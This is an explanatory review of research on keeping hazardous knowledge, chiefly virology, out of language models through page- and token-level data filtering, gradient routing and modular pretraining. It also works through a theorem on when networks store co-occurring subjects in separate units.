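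The figure of one in nine depends on which documents are filtered and on the classifier's threshold. The researchers also filtered 89 million documents for annealing, a short final phase of training on richer text. More than a third of these documents were scientific papers. The term list caught 9.36% of the 89 million, and the classifier placed 2.02% on target at a threshold of 0.5, or about one in five of those caught. At 0.0105, the threshold the researchers used for this phase, the classifier flagged 4.96%, more than half of those caught.

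These shares also don't describe the raw web, because the pretraining pages came from DCLM. Its builders had already selected pages from Common Crawl with the quality filter that doubled the share of science and technology in Wettig and colleagues' sample. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their filters on the corpus itself, because labelling enough pages would have been too much work. They expect that many of the removed pages were not what the filters were meant to catch.

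The examples of removed documents include a news report on oil prices that mentions a coronavirus variant, and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short. Neither explains anything about viruses, so under a strict definition neither is a virology page. Another removed document, a popular article ranking the deadliest viruses by how many people they kill, could count as virology with little general biology, like the 50 exceptional pages in the invented corpus. Whether virology ever appears without biology therefore depends on how the labellers define the two domains, and no one has counted the pages where it might.

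### Models trained on the filtered pages

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training text. The models have the same architecture and differ only in their data, so a reader can attribute differences in their scores to the filtering.

The strong filter removes every document that the term list catches, in both pretraining and annealing. The weak filter does the same in pretraining and uses the classifier only for the annealing data. Even the weak filter therefore removes about eight off-target pages for every target page in pretraining, which supplied ten-elevenths of the training text.

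The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, harder to guess | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
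| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

The table includes the second and third rows because many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the question. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left the 868 in the second row. For the third row, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the four options together, and count the most probable as its choice.

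Both filters lowered every WMDP-Bio score by between 8 and 13 percentage points. With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance. The general scores changed much less, apart from LAMBADA, which rose by seven points under the weak filter, showing how far a score can move for reasons unrelated to the target. Another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model at 51.9% on LAMBADA, almost five points higher than here, so small differences on any of these tests are weak evidence. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter summary of the work, the team wrote that it was surprised by how little the filtering affected unrelated knowledge.

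MMLU's biology questions are the most relevant to how closely virology and biology are linked. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the other subjects and included the results in their chart of general performance. They describe the filters' effects on general performance as minor, but they explicitly report no net loss only for abilities outside biology.

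### What intact biology scores show

The biology result shows that a model can learn school and college biology without the pages that teach most of the target knowledge. If most web explanations of basic biology had been on pages about viruses, removing those pages would have left the model weak in both subjects. The result probably also reflects how often the web repeats basic biology, since a model can learn how cells divide from any of many pages.

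A model trained on filtered pages may do well on general biology because it never had to store any virology. A different network trained on all the pages may use the same units for both subjects, so the filtered model's performance does not show that the unfiltered model keeps them in different places.

The test's biology score also excludes virology and medical genetics, because their questions overlap with WMDP-Bio. Filtering would probably do the most damage to knowledge of those subjects. A model could lose much of its knowledge of harmless virology, such as how vaccines work, without any change in its score for school biology.

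On a multiple-choice test, a model can recognise a correct answer that it couldn't produce unaided, and it can sometimes eliminate wrong answers without knowing the subject. The two MMLU biology exams together have only about 450 questions, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The unfiltered model answered only 45% of all MMLU questions correctly, so it had relatively little knowledge to lose.

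A more precise filter would give a clearer test. O'Brien and colleagues released a model for which they removed only the pages scoring above 0.5, less than 1% of the pretraining corpus, but left it out of their main tests. If its WMDP-Bio scores fell as far as those in the table, target pages alone would account for most of the loss. If they fell less, the ordinary biology pages that the broader filters removed must also have supplied some of the target knowledge.

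Two further experiments suggest that the filtered models lacked particular facts rather than the ability to understand biology. In one, the researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of target papers. The filtered models did poorly on the questions alone but well when the prompt included the abstract. In the other, the researchers trained the models further on 305 million tokens of target papers, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve their scores. The filtered models therefore appear unable to easily recover the missing facts from the biology they had learned.

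### A contrary result from OpenAI

OpenAI got a different result with its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered harmful text from the model's pretraining data, especially on hazardous biology, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cuts. The two perform similarly on general tests, so if the cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology. After removing both models' tendency to refuse, the researchers found that gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability, and concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

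Several differences between the two studies may explain their results. Halving the number of pages on a subject may leave most of its facts in the corpus, since the web repeats many of them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant page. The OpenAI comparison is also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and differences other than their biology data may affect their biology scores. Finally, gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, is much larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it may need to see a fact fewer times to learn it.

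Neither explanation has been tested directly. Training otherwise identical models on all, half, a tenth and none of the target pages would show whether the amount removed explains the difference, and repeating this with larger models would test the effect of size. Until those experiments are done, *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering works for models of that size when nearly all the target pages are removed, and weaker evidence for larger models or less complete removal.

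OpenAI's result also provides little evidence about whether virology and biology are separable. OpenAI cut biology-related data in general, and scores generally held up, so there was no loss in one subject to compare with the other.

### The six pairs compared

The four subjects make six pairs, and the published counts are relevant to only one. The table combines the three pairs that include security because the expectation is the same for each.

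| Pair | Published counts | What seems plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and biology | Indirect: 8.42% of pages use the target vocabulary, 0.94% are on target | Most virology pages contain biology, but few biology pages contain virology |
| Biology and chemistry | None found | Partial overlap, with many pages on each subject alone |
| Virology and chemistry | None found | Some overlap, mostly on pages that also contain biology |
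| Security and any of the others | None found | Very little overlap |

Even for virology and biology, the counts do not give the probability that a page about one also covers the other, in either direction. They show that many pages use virology vocabulary without being about the target topics, and the general biology papers show that biology often appears without virology. The claim that virology rarely appears without biology rests on plausibility and a few examples. It is a safe guess for research papers, since it is hard to describe how a virus reproduces without describing the cell it infects, but less safe for news, travel advice and public health notices.

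Chemistry and biology overlap in biochemistry and drug research. For instance, one document that the biology filter removed contains a question about which chemical changes would make an antibiotic work against resistant bacteria. But large parts of chemistry, such as metals, plastics and batteries, have little to do with living things. Probably, then, neither subject is nested in the other, and both conditional probabilities are well below 100%. Their overlap is the easiest of the missing figures to obtain, because the subject codes in *Essential-Web v1.0* already cover both.

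Virology and chemistry probably appear together mainly on pages about antiviral drugs, vaccines and disinfectants. Most of the drug and vaccine pages would also mention cells or proteins, so the two fields may be associated mostly through biology. A page on cleaning hospital surfaces would be an exception.

Computer security seems to share few pages with the other three subjects, but measuring the overlap requires careful labelling. The biology filter removed a programming forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering, for example. Such errors would make security and virology appear to share pages when they don't. Some pages do combine security with the other subjects, such as a report on a cyberattack against a vaccine manufacturer, a university's course list or a long collection of exam questions. These are probably a tiny fraction of the web, but a corpus of hundreds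 of millions of pages should contain some. Every combination of the four subjects may therefore occur somewhere, even where the subjects are very far from statistically independent.

Security shares more pages with computing than with virology, biology or chemistry. Pages about attacks on software usually discuss programming, networks or operating systems, much as pages about viruses discuss cells. A developer who wanted to filter out offensive security knowledge would therefore need to protect programming knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues needed to protect biology knowledge.

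## Do subjects that share a page also share sentences and words?

Training scores a language model on every token separately. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Each token's loss contributes separately to the weight updates.

When a page keeps two subjects in separate passages, developers can filter out the tokens on one subject and keep the rest. For example, a page might have 450 tokens on how cells make proteins and 50 on how influenza takes over that machinery. Deleting the page to keep a model ignorant of viruses would also remove the 450 tokens of ordinary biology. Excluding only the 50 influenza tokens from the training loss would keep the ordinary biology.

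When the network predicts a token, it also uses earlier tokens through attention, which passes information from one position in the text to later positions. The loss on influenza therefore also changes how the network processes the earlier text about proteins. Training rewards the network for using one subject to predict the other, even if the two never share a sentence.

### Labelling tokens by subject

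The most detailed evidence on mixing within pages comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They labelled the medical tokens in a web corpus and trained models without those tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

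Their definition of medicine includes virology, immunology, human physiology and the treatment of disease, but excludes non-medical genetics and biochemistry, as well as public health. Virology is therefore to be lost and much of general biology kept. This boundary resembles the one between virology and biology, although much of the medical text has nothing to do with viruses.

Labelling single words by hand would be slow, so Rathi and Radford took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a language model (the values of its units). It represents those values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any token. People can often name what a feature responds to. For example, one feature in this autoencoder responds to references to health and medical information.

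That autoencoder has about 16,000 features and describes one layer of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another classified the descriptions as medical or not. The researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above the average). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

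Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because the words that show whether a "virus" is medical may come after it. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) with recall (the share of medical tokens that it flags). Its F1 on held-out web pages was 0.894 out of 1, measured against the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors too.

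### How much of a page is medical

The training text was FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb. About 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so had some medical tokens but no more than one-tenth. A separate classifier for whole documents flagged 18% as medical. So 77%, 37% or 18% of these pages count as containing medicine, depending on the rule, and any page-level figure for co-occurrence depends on the same choice.

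The 77% is the least reliable of the three, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one token in 200 would find five medical tokens on a 1,000-token page that had none. The three figures also don't carry over to ordinary web text. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because, in early experiments, even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary FineWeb. Models this small need a corpus with more biomedical text than ordinary web text contains.

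Only half of the tokens in the documents that the page classifier flagged were medical. The other half would include connecting words and general remarks as well as text on other subjects, so it does not measure the share of biology. The figure also does not show whether subjects mix within sentences or between paragraphs, though both occur. One sample document praises hydroponic farming for saving water, and a single sentence in it mentions *E. coli* and salmonella on fresh vegetables.

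A model can learn from short fragments like that one. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, some of which quoted a little French. Users could get it to produce basic French. A filter that removed whole pages would have had to delete many English pages or leave the French in.

Counting by token also changes which combination of subjects is rare or missing. Few pages cover virology without biology. If each token gets only one label, virology tokens without the biology label become common, and no token can have both labels. Tokens, like pages, therefore need a separate yes/no label for each subject. One could then measure how often a biology token falls within 10, 50 or 500 tokens of a virology token.

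Existing tools can almost do this. The autoencoder would need enough features for each subject, and Rathi and Radford doubt it would have them for subjects harder than medicine. But they also trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its document or sentence, and these were only slightly worse at finding the medical tokens. Page labels for virology, such as those used for the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, might therefore be enough to train a token classifier.

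### Removing tokens instead of pages

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Masking preserves the context for the rest of the page, but the model can still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the non-medical words that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

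They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the loss on three kinds of text: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv papers (posted before peer review) for the neighbouring subject of biology, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else.

The fairest comparison between the two kinds of filter used models of 521 million parameters. The researchers varied how strictly each classifier flagged text, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model at each setting. At equal loss on medicine, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology. This fits the count above, since a page filter discards nearly one non-medical token for every medical one.

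The test favours token filtering in one way, because Rathi and Radford also used the autoencoder's labels to strip unrelated tokens from the test texts. The medical test text therefore consists of the kind of token the token classifier learned to find, whereas the page classifier learned from a language model's labels of whole documents.

To measure the effect of scale, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. For the page-filtered model, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew.

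The gap between 7,000 and 30 is less dramatic than it looks, because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05 (an invented figure), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 19% higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to require extrapolation. Compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters when developers scale the training text with model size, so models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters cover only about a 900-fold range of compute. The comparison also does not hold the harm to biology performance equal, because each filter ran at the setting that gave its classifier the best F1 score.

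Rathi and Radford plot the harm to the retained text across model sizes but don't give numbers. In their plots, token filtering comes close to the best available combination of high loss on medicine and low loss on the text to be kept at each size. Page filtering loses more of the retained text for the same effect. Stricter token filters did more damage to everything, although larger models recovered more of the retained knowledge from the remaining text.

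Flipping some of the classifier's labels at random made filtering much less effective, even when it increased errors only slightly. The classifier looks only for tokens that contain medical knowledge, but a passage without any could still improve a model's medical ability.

### Exam questions and free answers

Loss is a somewhat circular measure here, because masking acts directly on the loss. The researchers therefore also gave their largest models further training in answering questions, then tested how well they did. They left out the smaller models because these scored poorly even without filtering.

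The filtered models scored around chance on two medical benchmarks, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and MedQA-USMLE (questions in the style of the US licensing exam). According to the paper's text, scores on the retained subjects showed no noticeable damage, but according to the caption of its chart, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Other sciences and the humanities showed no effect. A small loss only in biology, the subject nearest to medicine, would be expected if the two share some tokens that matter for both.

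The difference was larger when the models answered in their own words. A language model judged their replies to common health questions, and token filtering made the replies about ten times less likely to be correct by one account in the paper and up to twenty times by another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking wrote about bullying, peer pressure and social media, while the page-filtered model wrote about contaminated food.

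Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a weighted sum of a network's activations, and it recognised medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a network can distinguish text on a subject from other text even if it has learned little about that subject. A successful probe also isn't evidence of dedicated units, because it may combine small contributions from thousands of units.

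### Confining virology to chosen units

Filtering changes the training text but doesn't control where the network stores what it learns. The alternative is to keep all the text and control which weights it changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this. The network makes its predictions as usual, but when training computes the weight adjustments, a mask blocks them outside a region the researchers chose. After training, they can delete that region and see what the model has lost.

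One virology experiment used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and directed the updates from 20 chosen tokens into the first 80 units of each of the first eight layers, 640 units in all. The tokens include "influenza", "herpes", "virus" and "vaccine", but also "DNA", "gene", "cell" and "tumor", which are common throughout biology. The method ignored the neighbouring words, so it would have treated the "cell" in "prison cell" as virology too.

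The researchers then deleted the 640 units and measured the loss on target papers from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and on general text from FineWeb-Edu. Next they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge by training on two of the target papers. The table shows how much higher the loss was than the intact model's.

| Test text | After deleting the units | After repair and retraining |
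|---|---|---|
| WMDP target papers | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same papers, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General text (FineWeb-Edu) | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the 640 units alone harmed performance on general text more than on virology. The units were evidently used for all kinds of text, so they were not usefully dedicated to virology at that point. The selective effect appeared only after the repair. The rise of 0.182 on the target papers is an increase of about 20% in perplexity, and the rise of 0.032 on general text is an increase of about 3%. This difference is real but modest for a method meant to remove a subject.

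In the second row, the loss rose almost as much on words outside the list, so the units held knowledge related to viruses beyond the 20 chosen tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that the updates from a few labelled tokens create useful features in the chosen region. These features then help predict related text, and the smaller prediction errors on that text make training less likely to build the same features elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they directed the updates for the token "California" into one coordinate of a network, and afterwards the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

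The virology test does not measure general biology separately. The loss on FineWeb-Edu is an average over every subject in it, so the model could have lost a lot of its knowledge of cell biology without changing the average much. This is a serious gap because the list includes "cell" and "DNA".

### Larger models and neighbouring subjects

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, filled part of that gap by measuring the subjects closest to the one they removed. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so the labels were as coarse as those in page-level studies. In each layer, the researchers reserved 64 of 4,096 units and one of 32 attention heads (attention's parallel parts). Articles labelled as biology could change only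 the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parts so that the model learned to do without them.

They compared the model with reserved units to two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter deleted only the biology articles, and the strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on the neighbouring subjects, the model with reserved units had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. But it learned more slowly, and on general knowledge the slowdown was equivalent to losing about 5% or 6% of the training compute.

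The filters show how much a model learns about one subject from articles on another. Deleting the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on everything. Deleting the articles on those three subjects as well made it worse at biology than deleting biology alone. The model therefore learns about these subjects from Wikipedia articles labelled biology, and learns some biology from articles with the other labels. Part of the reason must be that each article has only one label, since an article on antibiotics filed under medicine still explains bacteria.

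Shilov and colleagues measured how much a network learns about a subject outside the parts reserved for it when labels are missing. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved parts. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, and the rest of the network learned as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. This leakage was below 1%, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Leakage between virology and biology could be much higher, because they share many more words than Spanish and English do.

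*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. The researchers gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a small module in every layer, alongside a shared core. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the data would have, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect grew with model size. The researchers trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once, so those results have no measure of chance variation.

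Absorption also worked here. With half of the training data unlabelled, Roland and colleagues measured how much the models still knew about the subjects meant for removal, as the share of training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. This share was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for filtering, where the whole network learned the subject from the unlabelled text. They did not test the explanation directly, and they list it among their open questions.

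However, they labeled text by its source. The virology text came from papers in Europe PMC, an archive of life-science literature, and the core included FineWeb-Edu. An ordinary web page about influenza would presumably have counted as core text, so the virology module may hold mainly what research papers add to the information about viruses on the web. The main results also cover the core as a whole, with no separate figure for biology. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a target subject overlaps heavily with one to be kept.

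The two later studies disagree about how the damage is spread across tokens. In the modular models, switching off a module raised the loss mainly on a small set of tokens specific to the subject, which supports counting by token. Shilov and colleagues found a moderate rise across many biology tokens rather than an extreme rise on a few. The difference may come from the subjects or from the measures, since Shilov and colleagues adjusted their losses to discount words to which the model had merely come to assign very low probability.

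In all three routing experiments, researchers chose the units for a subject beforehand and used masks to force it there. The results show that virology or biology can be separated to a useful degree when training is arranged for that purpose. Token filtering shows something similar about the text, but Rathi and Radford did not examine which units their models used for biology. Absorption does not show that ordinary networks would drift towards specialised units, because labelled examples always started the process in these experiments. The signs are less encouraging where networks divide the work themselves. Some models learn which of several modules should process each token, and Roland and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting specialisation does not reliably follow subjects.

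## When does theory predict that co-occurring subjects get separate units?

In the routing experiments, researchers decided in advance which units would hold virology. Nobody makes that decision in ordinary training, so any separation must come from the data and the penalties that training puts on a network. The most exact theory of when this happens comes from neuroscience, where researchers want to know why some brain cells respond to a single thing, such as an animal's position, while others respond to several. The theory identifies the most efficient code for storing a set of variables in a network's units. That code is modular if each unit depends on at most one variable.

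### Independent variables

The starting point is a proof by Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. It assumes a network with two constraints modelled on brain cells. The first is that a unit's activity cannot be negative, because a cell cannot have a negative firing rate. The second limits energy use, measured as the sum of the units' squared activities, averaged over the data.

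In the proof, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant (the bias). The variables are independent and have mean zero, the same variance and the same range, from −a to a. The proof holds the total variance of the units constant, because otherwise the optimal network would have no activity.

Suppose a unit computes 0.8 times the first variable minus 0.6 times the second. Because the variables are independent, the first will sometimes be at its minimum, −a, while the second is at its maximum, a, so the weighted sum falls to −1.4a. The unit needs a bias of 1.4a to avoid going negative. Energy is the average squared activity, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The mean here is the bias, so the bias adds 1.96a² to the energy. Two separate units with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 have the same total variance but use less energy, because their biases are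 only 0.8a and 0.6a, which add 0.64a² + 0.36a² = a².

For any number of units and variables, the lowest energy for a given set of weights is

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)·C + a²·Σ |Mⱼₖ|·|Mⱼₗ|

Here σ² is the variance of each variable, C is the total variance of the units, and Mⱼₖ is the weight of unit j on variable k. The sum runs over all units and all pairs of different variables. The first term is constant, and the second is zero only if each unit has at most one non-zero weight.

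Simulations agreed with the proof. Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks to predict mixtures of six independent variables, and the variables got separate units only when training imposed every constraint. A penalty that only encouraged few units to be active did not have the same effect. In deeper networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, every layer separated the variables when the data mixed them linearly. When the data mixed them nonlinearly, only the later layers did.

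### From independence to range

Subjects on the web are far from independent, so this proof does not cover them. But the proof uses independence mainly to guarantee that two variables sometimes reach their extremes together, which can happen even when they are strongly correlated. Dorrell and colleagues therefore replaced independence with a weaker condition.

They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that converts a list of variables into unit activities and then reconstructs the variables exactly. Each unit is again a weighted sum plus a bias, and no activity may be negative. Among all such codes, the best one minimises

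average of ‖z‖² + λ·(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

where ‖z‖² is the sum of squared activities on one sample, ‖W_in‖² and ‖W_out‖² are the sums of the squared weights into and out of the units, and λ sets how much weights cost relative to activity.

A unit that adds two uncorrelated variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, needs a bias of 2 if both variables are ever −1 in the same sample. That bias adds 4 to the energy, while two separate units need a bias of 1 each and add only 2 in total. If the data contain no samples near the corner where both variables are −1, and the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1 and adds 1 to the energy, which is less than the separate units add. The two options add the same energy when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41, so separate units still add less when the gap in the corner is small, but not when it is large.

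The paper's main theorem states this comparison for any dataset. The cheapest code is modular if and only if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more variables,

( minᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ·s̄ⱼ(i) )² + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼ·wₖ·cov(j,k) > Σⱼ ( wⱼ·minᵢ s̄ⱼ(i) )²

In this formula, s̄ⱼ(i) is the value of variable j on sample i minus that variable's average, minᵢ is the lowest value over all samples, and cov(j,k) is the covariance of variables j and k. The sum counts each pair of variables twice. The theorem assumes that each variable's lowest value is no further from its average than its highest value is. If this doesn't hold for a variable, reversing its sign makes it hold.

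The first term on the left is the squared bias of a unit that mixes the variables with weights w, and the right side is the sum of the squared biases of the separate units that could replace it. The covariance term appears because a unit that adds two positively correlated variables is often high on both at once, which uses extra energy. If even one set of weights violates the inequality, the optimal code contains some mixing. The weight penalty λ does not appear because, for a given size of code, that penalty is also lowest when each variable has its own units.

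For range-independent variables, the theorem always predicts separate units, however rarely each extreme combination occurs.

### The theorem applied to biology and virology

Dorrell and colleagues do not discuss text, but we can test the condition on the invented corpus of one million pages. Each page is a sample, and each subject is a variable that is 1 if the page contains it and 0 if not. The averages are 0.02 for biology and 0.001 for virology, so after subtracting them, the lowest values are −0.02 and −0.001.

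In the fully nested version of the corpus, every virology page contains biology. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on biology and −1 on virology. Its weighted sum is lowest on pages with neither subject and on pages with both, where it is −0.02 + 0.001 = −0.019. The covariance is 0.001 − 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The left side is 0.019² − 2 × 0.00098, or about −0.0016, and the right side is 0.02² + 0.001², or about 0.0004. The inequality fails, so the optimal code mixes the two subjects.

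In the original corpus, 50 virology pages contain no biology. On those pages the same weighted sum is −0.02 − 0.999 = −1.019, and its square is about 1.038. The covariance term barely changes, so the left side is about 1.04, compared with 0.0004 on the right. To stay non-negative on those 50 pages, the mixed unit would need a bias of about 1, which would apply to all million pages.

The condition must hold for every set of weights, not only for 1 and −1. Let p and q be the shares of pages with biology and virology, and let x and y be the absolute values of the two weights. The table gives the difference between the two sides of the condition for each combination of signs when all four kinds of page exist.

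| Weight on biology | Weight on virology | Pages where the sum is lowest | Left side minus right side | Original corpus, x = y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Neither subject | 2xy × share with both | 0.0019 |
| + | − | Virology only | y²(1 − 2q) + 2xy × share with biology only | 1.036 |
| − | + | Biology only | x²(1 − 2p) + 2xy × share with virology only | 0.960 |
| − | − | Both subjects | x²(1 − 2p) + y²(1 − 2q) + 2xy × share with neither | 3.918 |

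For example, the lowest sum in the second row is −(xp + y(1 − q)). Its square contains the term 2xyp(1 − q), and the covariance term cancels all of this except 2xy times the share of pages with biology only. The other rows work the same way.

If both subjects appear on fewer than half the pages, no term in the table can be negative, and each row has at least one positive term. Two yes/no subjects that are both this rare therefore satisfy the condition whenever all four kinds of page exist, however strong their correlation. In the first row, a unit that adds the two subjects actually uses more energy as they share more pages, because it is twice as active on those pages and energy grows with the square of activity. The difference in that row falls to zero for subjects that never share a page, so one unit can serve both without extra activity. This matters when a network has more to store than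 it has units.

Dorrell and colleagues also give a geometric version of the theorem, which can mislead in cases like this one. It draws an ellipse from the covariances and lowest values, and predicts separate units if the data surround the ellipse. For strongly correlated variables the curve can be an unbounded hyperbola, and they conclude that the optimal code must then mix the variables. With two rare yes/no subjects, the curve is a hyperbola whenever they share more than twice as many pages as independence would predict. The invented corpus has 47.5 times as many, so the geometric version predicts mixing. The inequality, the result for range-independent variables and a direct comparison of the two codes all predict separate units. The geometric test is therefore reliable only when the curve is an ellipse.

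### What a mixed code can look like

Virology can still have its own unit when the theorem predicts mixing for the nested corpus. The modular code has one unit for biology and one for virology. With weights of 1, the biology unit is active on 2% of pages and the virology unit on 0.1%, so the total activity penalty is 0.021. An alternative code has one unit for virology and another for "biology but not virology". The second unit is active on 1.9% of pages, which lowers the total penalty to 0.020. The network can still reconstruct both subjects, since biology is present whenever either unit is active.

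This second code counts as mixed under the theorem because its "biology but not virology" unit depends on both variables. But the code also has a unit that responds only to virology. Deleting that unit would remove virology everywhere and biology from the 1,000 pages that contain both, while leaving the other 19,000 biology pages intact. A researcher looking for a dedicated virology unit would probably accept this one.

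These figures leave out the penalty on weights. With weights of 1 and −1, the alternative code raises the sum of squared weights from 4 to 6, so this complete switch reduces energy only if λ is below 0.0005. At higher values of λ, the theorem still predicts some mixing, possibly very little, because a slight move away from the modular code adds almost nothing to the weight penalty. The theorem tests whether the optimal code is perfectly modular, which is a stricter condition than a subject having a unit whose removal mainly harms that subject.

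### Experiments on missing corners

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the theorem on the linear autoencoders it describes. In a dataset they built, removing a single point changed the predicted best code from modular to mixed, and the actual best code changed the same way. Across many generated datasets, the theorem's inequality correctly predicted which of the best codes would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

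Another experiment went beyond the linear theory by using a network with 25 hidden ReLU units. The network saw a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel. Its task, called what-where regression, was to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region the pixel was, each as a number from 1 to 9. When training included every combination of the two numbers equally often, some units encoded only the region and others only the position within it. Networks without the non-negativity constraint and energy penalties mixed the two.

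The researchers then made the two numbers dependent by removing combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 table, removing combinations along the diagonals from the middle outwards, or including extra copies of the combinations on the diagonal. For the same amount of statistical dependence, removing a corner caused much more mixing than the other two changes. Removing only the extreme combination from the corner did not produce mixed units, but removing more of its neighbours did. This agrees with the calculation above, in which separate units are still more efficient when the gap is small.

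The result held in two other kinds of network. One was a nonlinear autoencoder that encoded three numbers in six units and reconstructed them. The other learned to represent six properties of the objects in about 12,000 images. It allowed negative activities, but heavily penalised weights and limited each unit to ten values. In both, missing corners reduced modularity more than correlations that left the corners in place did.

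Researchers tested rare combinations in networks that process sequences. In one task, a simulated animal moved around rooms, and the network had to report the animal's position and its distance from a reward. The reward could be anywhere in some rooms, but was always in one of two places in the others. As the second kind of room became more common, position and reward kept separate units until every room was of that kind. In another task, making the corners progressively rarer did make the units more mixed, but more slowly than removing the corners altogether. Rarity therefore matters in trained networks, although it has no role in the theorem.

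A third task showed how correlated variables can make separate units look mixed. The network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classed the third object's units as mixed, because its position was correlated with the other two. Similarly, a study that labelled only biology and virology might mistake a medicine unit for a mixture of the two.

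None of these experiments involved language. They all used small networks, at most a few variables, and data in which the researchers controlled which combinations appeared. They are good evidence that missing corners cause mixing under these constraints, and that the effect extends beyond linear networks.

### Fifty pages in a million

The theorem requires the network to reconstruct its variables perfectly on every sample, however unusual. A language model is instead trained to reduce its average error, and 50 pages in a million contribute very little to that average.

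Dorrell and colleagues illustrated the problem with a dataset of four points at the corners of a square, one of which they sampled only 1% of the time. With a high penalty for errors, the network represented the variables in separate units, but with a lower penalty it mixed them and made errors on the rare point.

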